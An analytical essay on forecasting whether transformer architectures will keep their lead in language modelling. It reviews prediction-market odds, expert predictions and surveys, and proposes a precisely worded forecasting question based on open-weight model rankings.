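An older Metaculus question, posted by Matthew_Barnett (not the Peter Barnett who catalogued innovations), asked whether transformer-derived architectures would still be state of the art for language modelling in December 2025. In October 2024, 61 forecasters gave this an 85 per cent chance. On the published evidence, the answer was yes. The survey that Dubach cites found only transformers at the top of the major benchmarks, and "transformer derived" would probably have covered the hybrids anyway. But one correct forecast is poor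 evidence of skill, since a forecast of 60 per cent would also have been right.

In October 2024, forecasters on two Metaculus questions gave the transformer an 85 per cent chance of keeping its lead until December 2025 and a 72 per cent chance of keeping it until January 2027. If we treat the questions as the same apart from the date, the forecasters saw a $1 - 0.72/0.85$, or 15 per cent, chance that it would lose its lead during 2026, assuming it had kept it until then. Two replacements in the previous 24 years would suggest about 8 per cent a year. The forecasters therefore expected change roughly twice as fast as history suggested, perhaps because Mamba was new and attracting a lot of attention. The comparison is rough because the wordings and the groups of forecasters differed.

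Manifold's traders give the transformer much lower odds at later dates. In October 2025, ten traders put the chance at 63 per cent that the most capable public model at the end of 2027 would be "transformer-like". Manifold's price for the first AGI being a transformer was 51 per cent on 1 February 2026 and 44 per cent three weeks later. That question has no fixed date, so its price combines forecasts of how long the transformer will last and how soon AGI will arrive.

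### What well-known researchers have predicted

At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2025, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, predicted that the current type of language model would last another three to five years. He said that within five years nobody in their right mind would use one as the central component of an AI system, and that he expected a new paradigm for AI architectures to emerge.

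LeCun's prediction has a deadline of January 2030 at the latest. It will be easy to check whether companies still build their main products around language models by then, but harder to judge whether a "new paradigm" has arrived. His own alternative changes what a model predicts and can use a transformer, so he could be right about the paradigm even if it still uses transformers.

Dubach quotes Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, telling a room of students that he bets there is another architecture to find that will be "as big of a gain as transformers were over LSTMs". Altman set no deadline, so failure to find one by any given date wouldn't prove him wrong. It is also unclear how large a gain he has in mind, since estimates of the transformer's gain differ so widely. He claims only that such an architecture exists, not that OpenAI or anyone else is close to finding it.

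Dubach thinks Altman is probably right because several mathematical results show that the transformer's worst weaknesses are built in, but the results are less decisive than he suggests. Feyza Duman Keles and colleagues proved that the computation self-attention needs must grow with the square of the text's length, unless a well-known conjecture about computation is false, which is a reason to look for something other than attention. But Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala's proof that language models must hallucinate at a certain rate covers any calibrated language model (one whose probabilities match actual frequencies), so it would apply to a new architecture too. Josh Alman and Hantao Yu found tasks on which no alternative that uses less computation can match attention. Dubach considers this the strongest mathematical argument for hybrids over a full replacement, which makes the single big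 leap Altman expects seem less likely.

According to a Manifold question on whether transformers are enough for AGI, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, gives a 50 per cent chance of AGI within the decade, though not through models built exactly like today's. The probability can count towards a forecaster's record once people agree on what AGI is, but the claim about how the models will be built predicts very little, because no leading model of 2030 is likely to be built exactly like one of 2025.

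Surveys gather more opinions, but they have the same problem. For a report published in March 2025, a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) surveyed 475 people, most of them academics. About three quarters thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. "Current approaches" could mean the architecture, the training method or the data, so this answer doesn't necessarily predict a new architecture. Someone who expected a transformer to reach AGI through a new kind of reinforcement learning could have answered the same way. The question also didn't include a date.

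AI Impacts came closer to asking about the effect of spending in its late-2023 survey of researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. It asked some of them to imagine that the previous decade had brought only half as much of one input, such as funding, researcher effort or the fall in the cost of computing, and to estimate how much slower progress would have been. But the question covers progress in AI as a whole rather than new architectures, and nobody can rerun the decade to check the answers. It would be more useful to ask researchers how many architectures they expect leading developers to adopt by a certain date if compute grows tenfold, and how many if it doesn't grow. If compute then grew about tenfold or hardly at all, anyone could check the matching forecast.

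### Did anyone foresee the transformer's reach?

Rush is a good witness on 2017 because he worked on machine translation and wrote *The Annotated Transformer*, a line-by-line guide that many researchers used to learn the design. He told Potts that the transformer was obviously useful right away because it improved translation, but he didn't think he could have foreseen how important it would become across machine learning.

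The transformer's inventors planned to go beyond the experiments in their paper and extend the model to images, audio and video. In the same month, several of them published *One Model To Learn Them All*, which combined attention with convolutions in a single network for translation, speech and images. But their plan wasn't a forecast that the extensions would work, and they didn't predict today's general-purpose language models in either paper.

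Sutskever said in 2023 that he and his colleagues at OpenAI saw the transformer's importance the day after the paper appeared. People tend to remember their past judgements as better than they were, but OpenAI released its first GPT model, a transformer trained on ordinary text, a year later. So a few people probably recognised early that the transformer solved the main problems of recurrent networks. If anyone put a probability on how far it would spread, the forecast hasn't become well known.

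Frankle told Unsupervised Learning that people often recognise breakthroughs only in hindsight, and that the real achievement is scaling an idea. If this is true, experts in 2026 may already know of the next dominant architecture without realising it. A forecasting question about whether somebody has made a breakthrough would then be impossible to resolve on time, so it is safer to ask which designs the leading models use on a given day.

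### Writing a question that resolves cleanly

The existing questions have several weaknesses. The wager's key terms are left to the judgment of the two people who stand to win or lose. Manifold's *Will the most capable, public multimodal model at the end of 2027* is a big improvement because Matthew Barnett lists the components that make a model transformer-like, but he alone decides which model is the most capable. Manifold's majority rule for the first AGI can give different answers for the same hybrid, depending on what its developer calls the layers. The question about whether transformers are enough for AGI relies partly on statements by leading researchers, who disagree.

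The criterion "most benchmarks" is also unreliable, because the best architecture depends on the task. Researchers at Ai2 compared their Olmo Hybrid with a transformer and found that the hybrid was better at predicting nouns, verbs and adjectives, as well as words that depend on following what is going on, such as pronouns. Its advantage almost disappeared on words that repeated earlier text. Choosing benchmarks with more or less copying could therefore shift the result either way.

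A cleaner question would name one public ranking, count layers by what they do, and include only models whose code anyone can inspect. For example:

> On 31 December 2029, will at least three of the five highest-scoring language models with downloadable weights on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index use attention in fewer than half of the layers that move information between tokens? The five can include only one model per developer, and none that a developer made by further training another developer's model. A layer uses attention if it stores separate entries for earlier tokens, or groups of tokens, and weighs them by how well they match the current token, even if it can access only some of them. A layer that only updates a memory of fixed size doesn't use attention, whatever its developer calls it. A layer that does both counts as attention, and a layer that runs twice counts once.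 The released code determines how each layer is classified. If two models tie, the older one ranks higher. If the index has closed, the question is void.

This wording is clear when applied to models from 2026. Kimi K3 and Qwen3.5 use attention in only about a quarter of their layers, so both would count towards a yes. MiMo-V2.6-Pro would not count, because its sliding-window layers still use attention. The rule on further training keeps retrained copies of K3 from filling several of the five places.

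Changing "fewer than half" to "none" would make the question about complete replacement. None of the 32 models from autumn 2026 in Raschka's gallery would meet that standard, so forecasters could post both versions to see whether hybrids are a transitional stage or a stable compromise.

The question has a serious weakness because it leaves out the closed models that lead most rankings. Including them would mean relying on leaks and rumours, and a narrower question is better than one nobody can check. The threshold of three out of five is also arbitrary, and Artificial Analysis could change how it calculates its index. Forecasters could also post the same question for the end of 2027 and 2028, to get some scores before the last one falls due.
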